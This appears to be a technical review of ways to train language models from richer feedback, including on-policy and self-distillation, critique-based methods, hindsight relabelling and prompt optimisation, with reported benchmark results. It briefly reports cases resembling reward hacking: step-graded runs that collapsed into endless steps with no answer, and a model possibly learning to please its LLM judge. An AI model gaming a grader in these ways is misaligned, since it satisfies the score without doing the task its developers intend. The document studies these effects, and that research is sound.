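If a task has a checker, its verdict can show when to trust the teacher. Akhondzadeh and colleagues published a simple rule for doing this in July 2026. For each attempt, they add up the log-probabilities of all its tokens, once under the teacher and once under the student. If the attempt scored above its group's average, the student trains on it only when the teacher's total is higher than the student's. The student trains on other attempts only when the teacher's total is lower.

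They tested the rule with a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a 14-billion-parameter teacher on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and following instructions. With answers of up to about 1,000 tokens, the untrained student averaged 42.7%, plain distillation 44.0% and distillation with the rule 46.9%. With about 8,000 tokens, the averages were 45.6%, 50.9% and 53.7%. Adding a verdict of at most one bit per attempt to thousands of token grades therefore raised the average by about 3 points. This fits Millidge's argument that relevance matters more than quantity. The main comparison doesn't include a student trained on verdicts alone, so it can't show how much the token grades added to the verdicts. Both distilled students also got worse at following instructions, though less so with the rule.

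The rule discarded about 10% of the tokens early in training and 30% later. It is crude because it accepts or rejects a whole attempt, even when the teacher is right about the first half and wrong about the second. Other methods use the verdict differently. *DiffGate* (2026) uses it to select which failed attempts receive the teacher's guidance. *Verify Before You Distill* has the teacher attempt each problem first and checks its answers before relying on its grades. Simply adding the two kinds of feedback seems to help little, since *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports only marginal gains from adding GRPO to plain distillation.

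### Denser rewards and the size of adapters

The student project by Gernitis, which found that denser rewards don't require larger adapters, also compared how much the model improved with each reward. Its 54 short runs used one algorithm and changed only the reward and the number of trainable parameters. The untrained model solved 37.5% of the test problems. Averaged over all adapter sizes, outcome rewards raised this to about 52% and a teacher's token grades to about 43%. Step grades from a process reward model raised it to 48% at their peak, but every run with step grades then collapsed to about zero as the model learned to write more and more steps without giving an answer. With step grades, the smallest adapter peaked at 46.7% and full training at 48.3%, a gap well within the noise.

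The densest reward therefore taught the least, which counts against the view that learning depends mainly on the number of bits. Gernitis suggests that the student was learning to resemble its teacher, and that right answers were only a by-product. The set-up probably made this worse, because the teacher's answers averaged about 3,200 tokens and the student's about 800, while the limit in training was 1,536. The student was therefore learning a style too long for the limit. The project used one small model, one kind of task and 100 test problems, which leaves an error of about 5 points either way, so its results are only weak evidence of how these rewards compare in general.

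### How widely developers used the method in 2026

By 2026 on-policy distillation was a standard part of training for several leading developers. Fu and colleagues list Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers reported using it or a close variant. Cui and colleagues add reports from DeepSeek and the Kimi team. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same procedure for small models that also process images. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) covers its spread to agents and to training with several teachers. Most of these reports come from Chinese developers, but companies that publish less may use it too.

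Developers mostly use this method to move abilities between models. Lambert describes how groups within a company can each train a specialist model, for instance in mathematics or programming, and then distil them into one final model. He names DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2-Flash as examples. The method can also restore lost abilities. Thinking Machines trained a model on company documents, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. With the original model as the teacher, the instruction-following score recovered to 83% and the company-question score rose to 41%.

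In July 2026 the research organisation LMSYS added the method to Miles, its training software. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* describes a test in which the teacher had learned through reinforcement learning to solve maths problems with much shorter reasoning. The student received only the teacher's grades, with no reward for right answers. Its attempts shrank from about 18,600 tokens to around 6,000, and its accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.5%.

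The two models normally need to divide text into tokens in the same way, so the method works best within one developer's family of models. When they don't, the teacher may penalise a token that means exactly what it would have written. Fu and colleagues found that ignoring a few such tokens raised a student's average on five maths tests from 36.4% to 40.7%. A harder limit is that the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from. Some developers now give the model itself extra information and let it act as its own teacher.

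## Learning from written feedback without a stronger model

A language model can often find its own mistake after reading an error message. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues published in January 2026, uses this ability for training. The model first writes an attempt from the question alone, as the student. The same model then rereads the attempt with the feedback, as the self-teacher, which changes the probability it gives to each token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the revised ones, so that the model makes the mistake less often when it has no feedback.

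### How a model grades its own attempt

One round of SDPO goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at a question.
2. Software runs each attempt and returns its output, such as an error message or a failed test.
3. The trainer builds a new prompt for each attempt, with the question, the feedback and an instruction to solve the question correctly. If any attempt in the group passed, the prompt shows that program as a sample solution and leaves out the error message.
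4. The trainer places the original attempt after this prompt, as if the model were writing it again, and the model computes the probability of every token without writing anything new.
5. An update moves the probabilities that the model gives without feedback towards those it gave with feedback.

In symbols, the update reduces the loss

L = Σ KL( π(· | x, text so far) ‖ π(· | x, f, text so far) )

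where x is the question, f is the feedback, and the sum covers every position in the attempt. The trainer holds the second set of probabilities fixed during the update. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but in SDPO each token has its own:

A = ln π(token | x, f, text so far) − ln π(token | x, text so far)

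Suppose the model gave the faulty division on line 73 a probability of 0.6 before reading the error message and 0.1 after. The advantage is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. A variable name whose probability stays at 0.5 gets an advantage of 0. If one attempt in a group of four passed, GRPO would give both tokens −0.25. If a safe division was the only alternative, its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9, and its advantage is ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.81. SDPO computes advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so it can reinforce the safe division even though the model didn't write it, while GRPO can do so only in an attempt that contains one.

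SDPO uses the same formula as distillation from a stronger teacher, which knows things the student doesn't. But in SDPO one model plays both roles, and the teacher's only extra information is the feedback. By the data processing inequality, thousands of token grades can't add more information about the task than the error message contained. The model uses what it already knows about programming to connect the message to the tokens that caused the crash.

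In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The feedback was "Don't include n." The revised probabilities differed much from the originals only in the part of the code that set the end of the range, although the feedback didn't mention any code.

The self-teacher needs to change slowly. When the team used the latest version of the student as the teacher, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy on a programming benchmark was 36.1%. A teacher frozen at the start of training gave 48.8%, and a blend of the original and current models gave 50.6%. Training was also more stable with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

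### Results with error messages

The main experiment used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Training used half of each problem's tests, and evaluation used all of them. But Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that training and evaluation used the same problems. The experiment therefore compares how fast the methods learn a fixed set of problems, and gives little evidence about how they perform on new ones.

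Hübotter and colleagues also varied the feedback, which helps to separate the effect of the error messages from that of a better algorithm. By step 60, SDPO had reached 42.6% when the only feedback was a passing program from the same group, 39.9% with only the output of the software, and 48.3% with both. Finding a passing program requires only the checker's verdicts, so the run that reached 42.6% used no more information from the checker than GRPO receives. Its score is only slightly above GRPO's final 41.2%, and the difference could be noise. Most of SDPO's lead on these problems therefore seems to come from the error messages. Since the standard prompt includes them only when the whole group has failed, they probably help by letting the model learn from groups that would give GRPO no update.

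In another variant, the team averaged the token advantages to give each attempt a single number, as in GRPO. This version did worse than the full method but still beat GRPO. Rich feedback can therefore help even when it is reduced to one number per attempt, and grading each token adds a further gain. Training the student on successful new solutions written by the self-teacher worked less well, reaching 42.7% despite generating twice as much text.

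Error messages have their clearest advantage on problems that a model almost never solves, because GRPO can't start learning until an attempt passes. On each of nine LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. SDPO trained the model on one of these problems at a time, updating it after every 16 attempts. SDPO reached a 22% chance of a solution in about a third as many attempts as either the unchanged model or a model that kept its earlier feedback in its prompt. After 2,750 attempts, the chances were 53.2% for SDPO, 41.5% for the unchanged model and 35.6% for the model with feedback in its prompt.

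On most of the hard problems, the self-teacher never succeeded when it wrote a fresh answer after seeing one round of feedback. Its grades still pushed the student away from particular mistakes, and the student's next attempts produced new feedback. The sample was only nine problems, though, and the team had left out problems that none of the three methods solved.

### Results with scores alone

SDPO can also work when the checker returns only a score, by using passing attempts as feedback for failed ones. Hübotter and colleagues tested this with two models on questions in chemistry, physics, biology and materials science, and on a task that required calling software tools. They report an average of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO after five hours of training.

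SDPO won seven of the ten comparisons. It lost by about 3 points on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo3-7B-Instruct. Much of its average lead came from chemistry with the Olmo model, which scored 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. Without that comparison, the lead shrinks to about 1 point. Both methods learned from the same verdicts, so any gain from SDPO here came from the algorithm, not from richer feedback. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, with fewer loops of repeated reasoning.

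### Training on solutions, rewrites and critiques

SDPO changes the probabilities of tokens in the failed attempt. Several related methods use other feedback or train on other text. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which gives the self-teacher a worked solution to the problem. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a critic comments on each attempt and the model revises it. One version of the method trains the model to write the revised answer from the question alone, and the other trains it to predict the critic's comments. Critique-GRPO, from *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), generates rewrites only when every attempt in a group has failed, then adds some of them to the group.

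| Method | Feedback | Text the model trains on | What sets the size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Error message or a passing attempt | Its first attempt | Change in each token's probability |
| OPSD | A worked solution | Its first attempt | Gap between the two sets of probabilities |
| Text feedback, self-distillation | A critic's comments | Its revised answer | Reward compared with first attempts |
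| Text feedback, prediction | A critic's comments | The comments | Error in predicting each token |
| Critique-GRPO | A critique, or just "incorrect" | First attempts and rewrites | Reward compared with the whole group |

OPSD's main benefit was that it needed fewer generated tokens than GRPO. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model, it needed 8 to 12 times fewer for comparable performance. It used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,384 tokens each. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 50.0% before training, 51.3% after GRPO and 52.2% after OPSD. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, OPSD did slightly worse than GRPO. A more powerful model had written the worked solutions, so OPSD still benefits from a stronger teacher even though it doesn't run one during training.

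Song and colleagues calculate each revision's advantage by comparing its reward with the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose one of four first attempts passes, and after reading the comments the model gets all four revisions right. Each revision then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. If the revisions were compared with one another, each would have an advantage of 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

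The gains were large on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With no feedback at test time, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 5.8% before training, 37.3% after GRPO, 80.2% after self-distillation and 88.0% after learning to predict the comments. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, GRPO reached 52.6% and the two new methods 54.8% and 56.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded both the first answers and the revisions produced slightly less accurate first answers than GRPO, with 35.2% correct on the puzzles and 52.3% on MATH500.

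Self-distillation worked less well when the team replaced the comments with a sentence stating only whether the model's answer was correct, so the content of the comments mattered. But the critic was a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the student, and its comments may have passed on knowledge that the student lacked. The experiment shows that a model can learn more from written comments than from being told only whether its answer is correct, but not that it can do so without a stronger model writing the comments.

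Zhang and colleagues report that Critique-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight reasoning tests to about 4.5 points above GRPO's. In the experiment most relevant to self-teaching, the model wrote its own critiques and scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, 16.7 points more than with GRPO, or five more of the exam's 30 problems.

A smaller experiment by the same team compares kinds of feedback. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still failed 29% of its training problems in all four tries. When told only that its solution was incorrect, the model fixed 7.1% of these problems. Adding the right answer, which contains more bits, made no difference (6.9%). With a step-by-step critique, it fixed 55.4%, even though only 60% of the critiques were valid. This fits the example of the hidden chain of reasoning, in which knowing the position of the first mistake helped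 far more than a verdict. The critic may also have corrected some steps, in which case part of the gain came from the critic's own mathematical ability.

### Why a better teacher can lower the score

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that moving a student towards a better teacher can make the student worse. Their example has three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The last two columns below show the effect of one small step (size 0.1, ignoring smaller terms), first with the KL divergence in SDPO's loss and then with the loss they propose instead.

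| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a KL step | After a step with the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The teacher is better on average because it gives the excellent answer more often than the student does, but it also rarely gives the mediocre one. The KL update depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's and student's probabilities for each answer. The student gives the mediocre answer nine times as often as the teacher does, so the update sharply lowers that answer's probability. Most of the lost probability goes to the bad answer, which was already common, so the student ends up worse than it started.

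The damage in this example is temporary, because with a fixed teacher and enough training, the student would eventually match the teacher and earn 0.325. In SDPO, however, the teacher usually changes during training, and training stops long before the two agree, so the student may not recover.

The proposed remedy, DistIL, is a version of DAgger, an older method in which an expert advises a learner in the situations the learner gets itself into. DistIL reduces the forward cross-entropy

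−Σ π_teacher(token) × ln π_student(token)

which raises each token in proportion to the teacher's probability for it. A small step then moves the student straight towards the teacher, and the average reward rises by the step size times the gap between them, here 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The proof assumes that the teacher is better on average, that the model is flexible enough to move in the required direction, and that the step doesn't change the situations the student meets.

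DistIL also gives each token credit or blame for how much the student and teacher disagree later in the attempt. Agrawal and colleagues support this with a two-step task in which updates that ignore later disagreement leave the reward at 1/3, while the full update raises it to 2/5. That example is less convincing, because the teacher earns only 1/3. The full update steers the student away from a first choice that leads to disagreement, and the reward rises because the task happens to reward one of the other choices. If the task had rewarded the avoided choice, the full update would have lowered the reward to 1/5.

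DistIL averaged 76.1% on the four science subjects with Qwen3-8B, compared with 73.0% for SDPO. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. These leads are small compared with the variation between runs of the same method. For example, Hübotter and colleagues reported 56.8% for SDPO on biology, while Agrawal and colleagues got 63.6%.

The contrast with GRPO was clearer on very hard maths problems, where GRPO learned nothing because no attempt ever passed. With worked solutions as feedback, DistIL raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 55.3%, and OPSD raised it to 51.5%.

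### When the teacher has seen the solution

Kim and colleagues found that training models with SDPO on about 14,000 varied maths problems made the models worse. When SDPO used full solutions as feedback, the AIME 2024 score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%.

Their explanation is that a teacher who has seen the solution has no reason to express doubt. The DeepSeek model used about 183 words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" in an average answer of 13,000 tokens without help, but only about 9 in 1,900 tokens when it was shown the solution. Training a student to match such a teacher's probabilities discourages it from expressing doubt, but the student won't have the solution at test time and may need to notice when it has gone wrong.

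To test this, the team trained the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Training on the answers written without help lowered its AIME 2024 score slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on the confident ones lowered it to 20.2%. In another run, the team used GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express doubt, and the model's answers became shorter and less accurate. The decline was smaller than with SDPO, perhaps because a model can express doubt in many other words.

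More informative feedback therefore taught the model less in this case. When Kim and colleagues removed the long reasoning from the solutions and kept only the final write-up, SDPO harmed performance less, but the models still scored below their starting point on AIME 2024.

SDPO may have done so well in chemistry because the problems vary little, with only six main types of question in the dataset. With up to 128 maths problems to train on, SDPO quickly reached high scores on those problems, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. On unseen maths problems, its models did worse than the untrained model, even when they had trained on the full set.

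In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked whether the content of the solution matters at all. They trained five models with OPSD and varied what the self-teacher saw. The table shows the average change in score on four maths competitions, in percentage points.

| What the self-teacher saw | Attempts of up to 256 tokens | Attempts of up to 1,024 tokens |
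|---|---|---|
| The solution to the problem | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| The solution to a different problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Only the right answer | −3.7 | −5.0 |

With the longer attempts, an irrelevant solution did no more harm than the real one. In a separate test, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when the teacher's prompt included correct answers, and to 42.2% when it included incorrect ones. The gain from incorrect answers can't have come from information about the problems. Li and colleagues suggest that any extra text in the prompt changes how the model writes, and that training copies this change along with whatever the teacher worked out from the text.

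They traced another gain to the same cause. Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode with long reasoning and a mode that answers more directly. When the teacher used the thinking mode and the student used the direct one, training raised the average score in thinking mode from 53.5% to 56.2%. With no solution in the teacher's prompt, it still rose to 55.4%. Zhao and colleagues had disclosed a similar mismatch in their experiments, where only the teacher's prompt used the thinking format. Some of OPSD's narrow lead over GRPO may therefore not come from the worked solutions.

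A loss of doubt can't explain all of these failures. Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 2.8 points and answers became 18% longer when student and teacher both used the thinking mode, whereas the models in Kim and colleagues' runs wrote less.

DistIL's new loss might not have prevented the declines either. For a fixed teacher, the forward cross-entropy at one token differs only by a constant from KL(teacher ‖ student). Li and colleagues used that divergence by default, with a cap on very large terms, and five of seven models still got worse at mathematics. The guarantee requires a teacher that is better than the student in the situations it grades, and a model that has read one solution may be no better at continuing an attempt that used a different approach.

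OPSD still needs very little compute. Fifty steps with the 1.7-billion-parameter model took 0.66 GPU hours, compared with 114 for GRPO, and gave a slightly higher maths score (38.0% against 37.1%). With the 8-billion-parameter model, both methods lowered the score, and OPSD lowered it more. OPSD's results also depend heavily on the model's earlier training. Li and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on worked solutions, after which it scored 34.7%. OPSD then reduced the score to 2.0%, and nearly all the answers lost the required format.

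Similar breakdowns occur in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens together instead of writing strictly from left to right. *Learning from the Self-future* (2026) reports that self-distillation usually helped such a model but sometimes caused a catastrophic decline after its performance peaked.

Most of these failures involved maths solutions, so they are stronger evidence against OPSD than against learning from error messages. An error message reveals much less of the solution and may leave the teacher more uncertain. None of these studies trained a model on error messages from a wide range of programming problems and then tested it on new ones.

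### Weak readers and unreliable critics

A self-teacher is useful only if it can interpret the feedback. On LiveCodeBench, Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and much larger at 8 billion. The 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. Giving 90% of the weight to GRPO's advantage and 10% to SDPO's worked much better than SDPO alone for the smallest Qwen3 model, but slightly worse for the largest. The team expects stronger models to benefit more, though it tested no Qwen3 model larger than 8 billion parameters.

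The feedback can also be wrong. An error message usually describes what happened accurately, even if the cause lies elsewhere, but a critic can wrongly identify a line as the mistake. SDPO would then make that line less likely, because its loss doesn't compare the self-teacher's judgment with the verdict. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not be able to learn from misleading feedback.

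Training on rewrites offers some protection against false critiques if a reliable checker scores the rewrites, because a false critique will usually lead to a failed rewrite, which training discourages. The protection weakens when the critic also sets the reward. In the version of Critique-GRPO that uses a model as critic, each critique ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect, and that verdict becomes the reward, so one misjudgment makes both the advice and the score wrong.

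Creative writing has no independent checker, so Song and colleagues used language models to judge their results on two writing benchmarks. On LitBench, a set of stories, self-distillation scored 8.80 out of 10 and GRPO 6.83. The lead was smaller on WritingBench, at 6.71 to 5.92. This may be because WritingBench covers kinds of writing that the model hadn't practised, but the model may also have learned to write what its training judge scores highly. Ratings from human readers would help distinguish these explanations.

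## Learning from what the agent observed as well as from its score

Patel contrasts pass-or-fail training with how an entrepreneur learns from a failed company. The failure itself is one bit of information, and it accounts for very little of what the entrepreneur knows when she starts the next company. She has also seen how customers reacted to the price, which hires worked out and how long everything took.

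An agent observes far more than its score, including web pages, the output of programs and the position of its own arm. A policy gradient normally trains the agent to choose actions, not to understand what follows them. The agent can use its observations by treating a failed attempt as a success at a different goal, by learning to predict the effects of its actions, or by writing down lessons. Schulman's one-bit limit may not apply to learning by prediction.

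Most of the extra information in an agent's observations is about what its actions do, not which results earn a reward. After a failed attempt at the 20-switch lock, an agent knows that pressing switch 7 moves switch 7, but it has ruled out only one setting of the switches. Observations therefore help more when an agent knows its goal but not how to reach it.

### Treating a failure as a success at something else

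*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further right, so the player now knows how to hit that spot.

Their simplest test resembles the lock, except that the agent is shown the target. It receives a random row of n bits and a random target row, and it may flip one bit per step for n steps. The reward is −1 at each step unless the row matches the target. A person would solve this immediately, but an untrained network hasn't learned what its actions do or that the target matters. With 50 bits there are about 10^15 possible rows, and an attempt visits at most 51 of them, so the agent almost never succeeds by chance.

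Hindsight experience replay adds one step to ordinary training:

1. The agent tries to reach the target, usually fails, and stores every step of the attempt.
2. It stores a second copy in which the target is the row where the attempt ended, and recalculates the rewards. The copy now ends in success.
3. The network learns from both copies.

A standard algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible rows, without the second copy, and up to 50 bits with it. The agent received no extra feedback from outside, but it needed a network that takes the goal as an input, a rule for calculating the reward for any goal, and an algorithm that can learn from attempts made for another purpose.

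Policy gradients need a correction to learn from relabelled goals, because they learn from what the current policy does with the goal it was given. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) supplies one. On an 8-bit bit-flipping task, a version with a baseline found an excellent policy more than 400 batches sooner than ordinary policy gradients, though the policy then got worse with further training. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that hindsight policy gradients made no progress with 50 bits, where the original relabelling method still worked. The benefit of relabelling therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the data.

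Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up an object. With a reward only for success, the standard algorithm failed at all three tasks, but with relabelling it solved them almost perfectly. The team then tried rewards based on the object's distance from the target, which measure progress at every step. With these rewards, the algorithm solved none of the tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box at all, probably because clumsy pushes lowered its score.

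Substitute goals worked best when they were states that the agent reached later in the same attempt, with four or eight substitutes for each step. States picked at random from the whole of training worked worst. Using more than eight substitutes also hurt performance, because too little of the training data then kept the agent's real goals. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found a similar trade-off when they added relabelling to AlphaZero, a program that learns with the help of search. It struggled with sparse rewards when too few attempts were relabelled and became unstable when too many were.

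Relabelling can fail even with well-chosen substitutes. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization* describes a navigation task in which the method's performance fell drastically as the number of dimensions grew, probably because the places an agent reaches by accident are then rarely close to the places it has to reach. The programming puzzle has a similar difficulty. A program that sorts numbers in the wrong order can be relabelled as a correct answer to a different request, but a program that crashes is harder to relabel because few people would ask for one.

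### Describing what the agent did

A robot can calculate where a puck stopped, but it can't always describe its behaviour in the words people use for requests. In *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021), a teacher provides the description. In their example, a person asks the agent to enter a house, go left and stop outside the bathroom. The agent walks towards a pool table instead, and the teacher describes its path in words that begin "Walk through the living room and turn left". The agent then trains to take that path when given that description as a request.

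The teacher describes each attempt but never judges it or shows the right path. From these descriptions, the agent can learn how words correspond to behaviour and reuse the parts. If it receives "turn right, walk to the bedroom" after one attempt and "go to the kitchen" after another, it has most of what it needs to follow "turn right, walk to the kitchen".

The team compared descriptions with demonstrations and scores on two tasks, navigating through photographs of real buildings and editing words on request. To make an edit, such as replacing every n with c, the agent had to write a regular expression (a compact code for text patterns). The episode columns show how many episodes the agent needed to reach 30% in navigation and 85% in word editing.

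| Feedback | Navigation, success rate | Episodes needed | Word editing, success rate | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32.0% | 45,000 | 93.0% | 118,000 |
| Descriptions | 31.9% | 406,000 | 89.0% | 573,000 |
| Pass or fail | 20.5% | Never reached | 0% | Never reached |
| Distance to the goal | 11.3% | Never reached | 0% | Never reached |

Agents that learned from descriptions were almost as accurate as those that learned from demonstrations, but took five to nine times as many episodes. Agents that learned from scores alone were much less accurate, even after more than a million episodes. In navigation, they did worse with a graded score than with a pass-or-fail score.

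The comparison with scores isn't quite even, though. The description method also used a policy for generating plausible behaviour, such as paths that don't loop, and without it the agent learned almost nothing. The paper mentions no such help for the agents that learned from scores. The teachers were simulations built from human data, so the experiment doesn't measure how long real people would take.

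Each kind of feedback requires something different from the teacher. In word editing, a teacher who demonstrates an edit must be able to write regular expressions, while one who describes it only has to compare the words before and after. A teacher who gives a score only has to recognise success, but the agent must then work out how to achieve it. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that descriptions are best overall, because a description may be more or less tedious to give than a demonstration.

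Descriptions can also be ambiguous or irrelevant. A teacher who sees "embolden" become "emboldec" might write "replace the last letter with c" when the agent's rule was to replace every n with c. The team's teacher therefore looked at several words before describing the rule. If people mostly ask for the kitchen, descriptions of walks around the garage are accurate but of little use. On word editing, an agent that kept exploring without aiming at the requests scored 55.7%, while one that gradually shifted to attempting them scored 88.0%.

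In *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024) study how fast an agent can learn from a teacher's descriptions of its behaviour. They measure success by the probability that the teacher would describe the agent's behaviour with the original request. With K possible behaviours and T rounds, they prove that the regret of any algorithm can grow like √(KT), the same rate as in the bandit setting, where the agent sees only a score. In their worst case, the teacher has only two descriptions and picks between them at random, except for a slight preference after one particular behaviour. The agent has to try the behaviours one by one to find that one, so the descriptions help no more than scores would.

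Suppose behaviours share d features that determine how likely the teacher is to use each description, and the agent can already recognise those features. Ignoring logarithms of T, the regret of the team's algorithm then grows at most like √(d × T × ln N), where N is the number of candidate models of the teacher. The bound no longer depends on the number of possible behaviours, which is essential in navigation, where the number of paths grows exponentially with their length.

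A description covers only what the agent did. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2022) studies advice about what it should have done, such as "Open the blue door". After a failed attempt, a coach can add advice at several points along the path, and a policy already trained to follow advice supplies better actions for the agent to copy. This corrects the agent's actions instead of changing its goal. It takes less human effort than standard reinforcement learning, but the coach must know a way to the goal, and the agent first needs rewards to learn what the advice means.

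### Predicting the consequences of actions

Model-based reinforcement learning trains an agent to predict the results of its actions. In the traditional version, a separate network predicts the next state and reward, and the agent uses these predictions to plan or practise. Every step provides something to predict, whether or not the attempt succeeds. For example, a 500-token error message would contain around 500 bits, at about 1 bit per token.

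*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models without using any rewards. The method starts from an expert's demonstrations. At each point in a demonstration, the model proposes several other actions, and software carries them out and records what happens. On a flight-booking site, for example, the model might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The model trains to predict these results, word by word, and then trains on the expert's actions as usual. Because the same model does both, it can use what it learned about the site when it chooses an action.

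The team tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments, including shopping sites, household tasks and travel planning. Adding prediction beat imitating the expert alone in all 24 comparisons, by 0.9 to 18.4 percentage points. On the shopping site, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 47.3% to 58.6%. With prediction added, the model still did better when trained on an eighth of the demonstrations than it did with imitation alone on all of them.

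In a further test, the model learned only that each of the same alternative actions was worse than the expert's choice. It reached 53.1% on the shopping site before training collapsed. Seeing what the actions led to therefore helped more than learning only that they were worse, although the collapse suggests that part of the difference came from the training method.

Rewards were still useful after the model had learned from prediction. When the team continued training with GRPO in three environments, models that had learned from consequences did better than models that had only imitated the expert. GRPO without any earlier training on the tasks did worst. The model learned what to aim for from the demonstrations and how the environment responds from the predictions, and training on rewards then improved its choices.

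Millidge's objection to counting bits in next-word training also applies here. An advertisement on a shopping page counts toward the prediction error like any other text, even if only the price affects whether the purchase is right. Zhang and colleagues found that prediction helped most where the environment responds consistently, as on the shopping site. The gains were small, at 0.9 to 3.3 points, in a document-search task, perhaps because the text of a search result depends mostly on facts about the world rather than on the agent's action.

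In a variant of the method, the model sees what the expert's action and an alternative each led to, then explains why the expert's was better. It then trains to produce the explanation followed by the action. In travel planning, this beat imitation by 12.8 to 15.0 points and did better than prediction, because the explanations could include the budget or other constraint that a bad choice would break.

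The explanations were useful only if the model had seen the results of alternative actions. When it had to justify the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, training on its explanations lowered the shopping score from 47.3% to 25.0%. Gains were also smaller when the model compared too many alternatives, partly because some of them would have worked too, so the model was explaining a difference that didn't exist.

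### Writing down lessons

A model can also keep what it learned as text. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves an agent's prompt, the written instructions it receives with every task, and leaves the model's parameters alone. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argue that language is often a richer medium for learning than updates based on a score. One round goes like this:

1. Choose a prompt from the current pool, which starts with a single simple one. Only prompts that hold the best score on at least one validation task are eligible, and those that lead on more tasks are more likely to be chosen.
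2. Run the agent with it on a few training tasks. Record the agent's reasoning, its use of tools, its scores and any text from the checker, such as compiler errors.
3. Have a language model read these records, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the same tasks with the new prompt. If the score improves, add the prompt to the pool and test it on all the validation tasks.

When the attempts run out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation tasks. In one case, the original prompt was a single line asking for a search query, and the final prompt was many paragraphs long. One of its lessons was to search for the wider region if the question is about that region but the first document covers only a small parish.

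The team compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts at each task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
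| PUPA (getting help without revealing private data) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2% | 48.9% | 54.9% | 3,936 |

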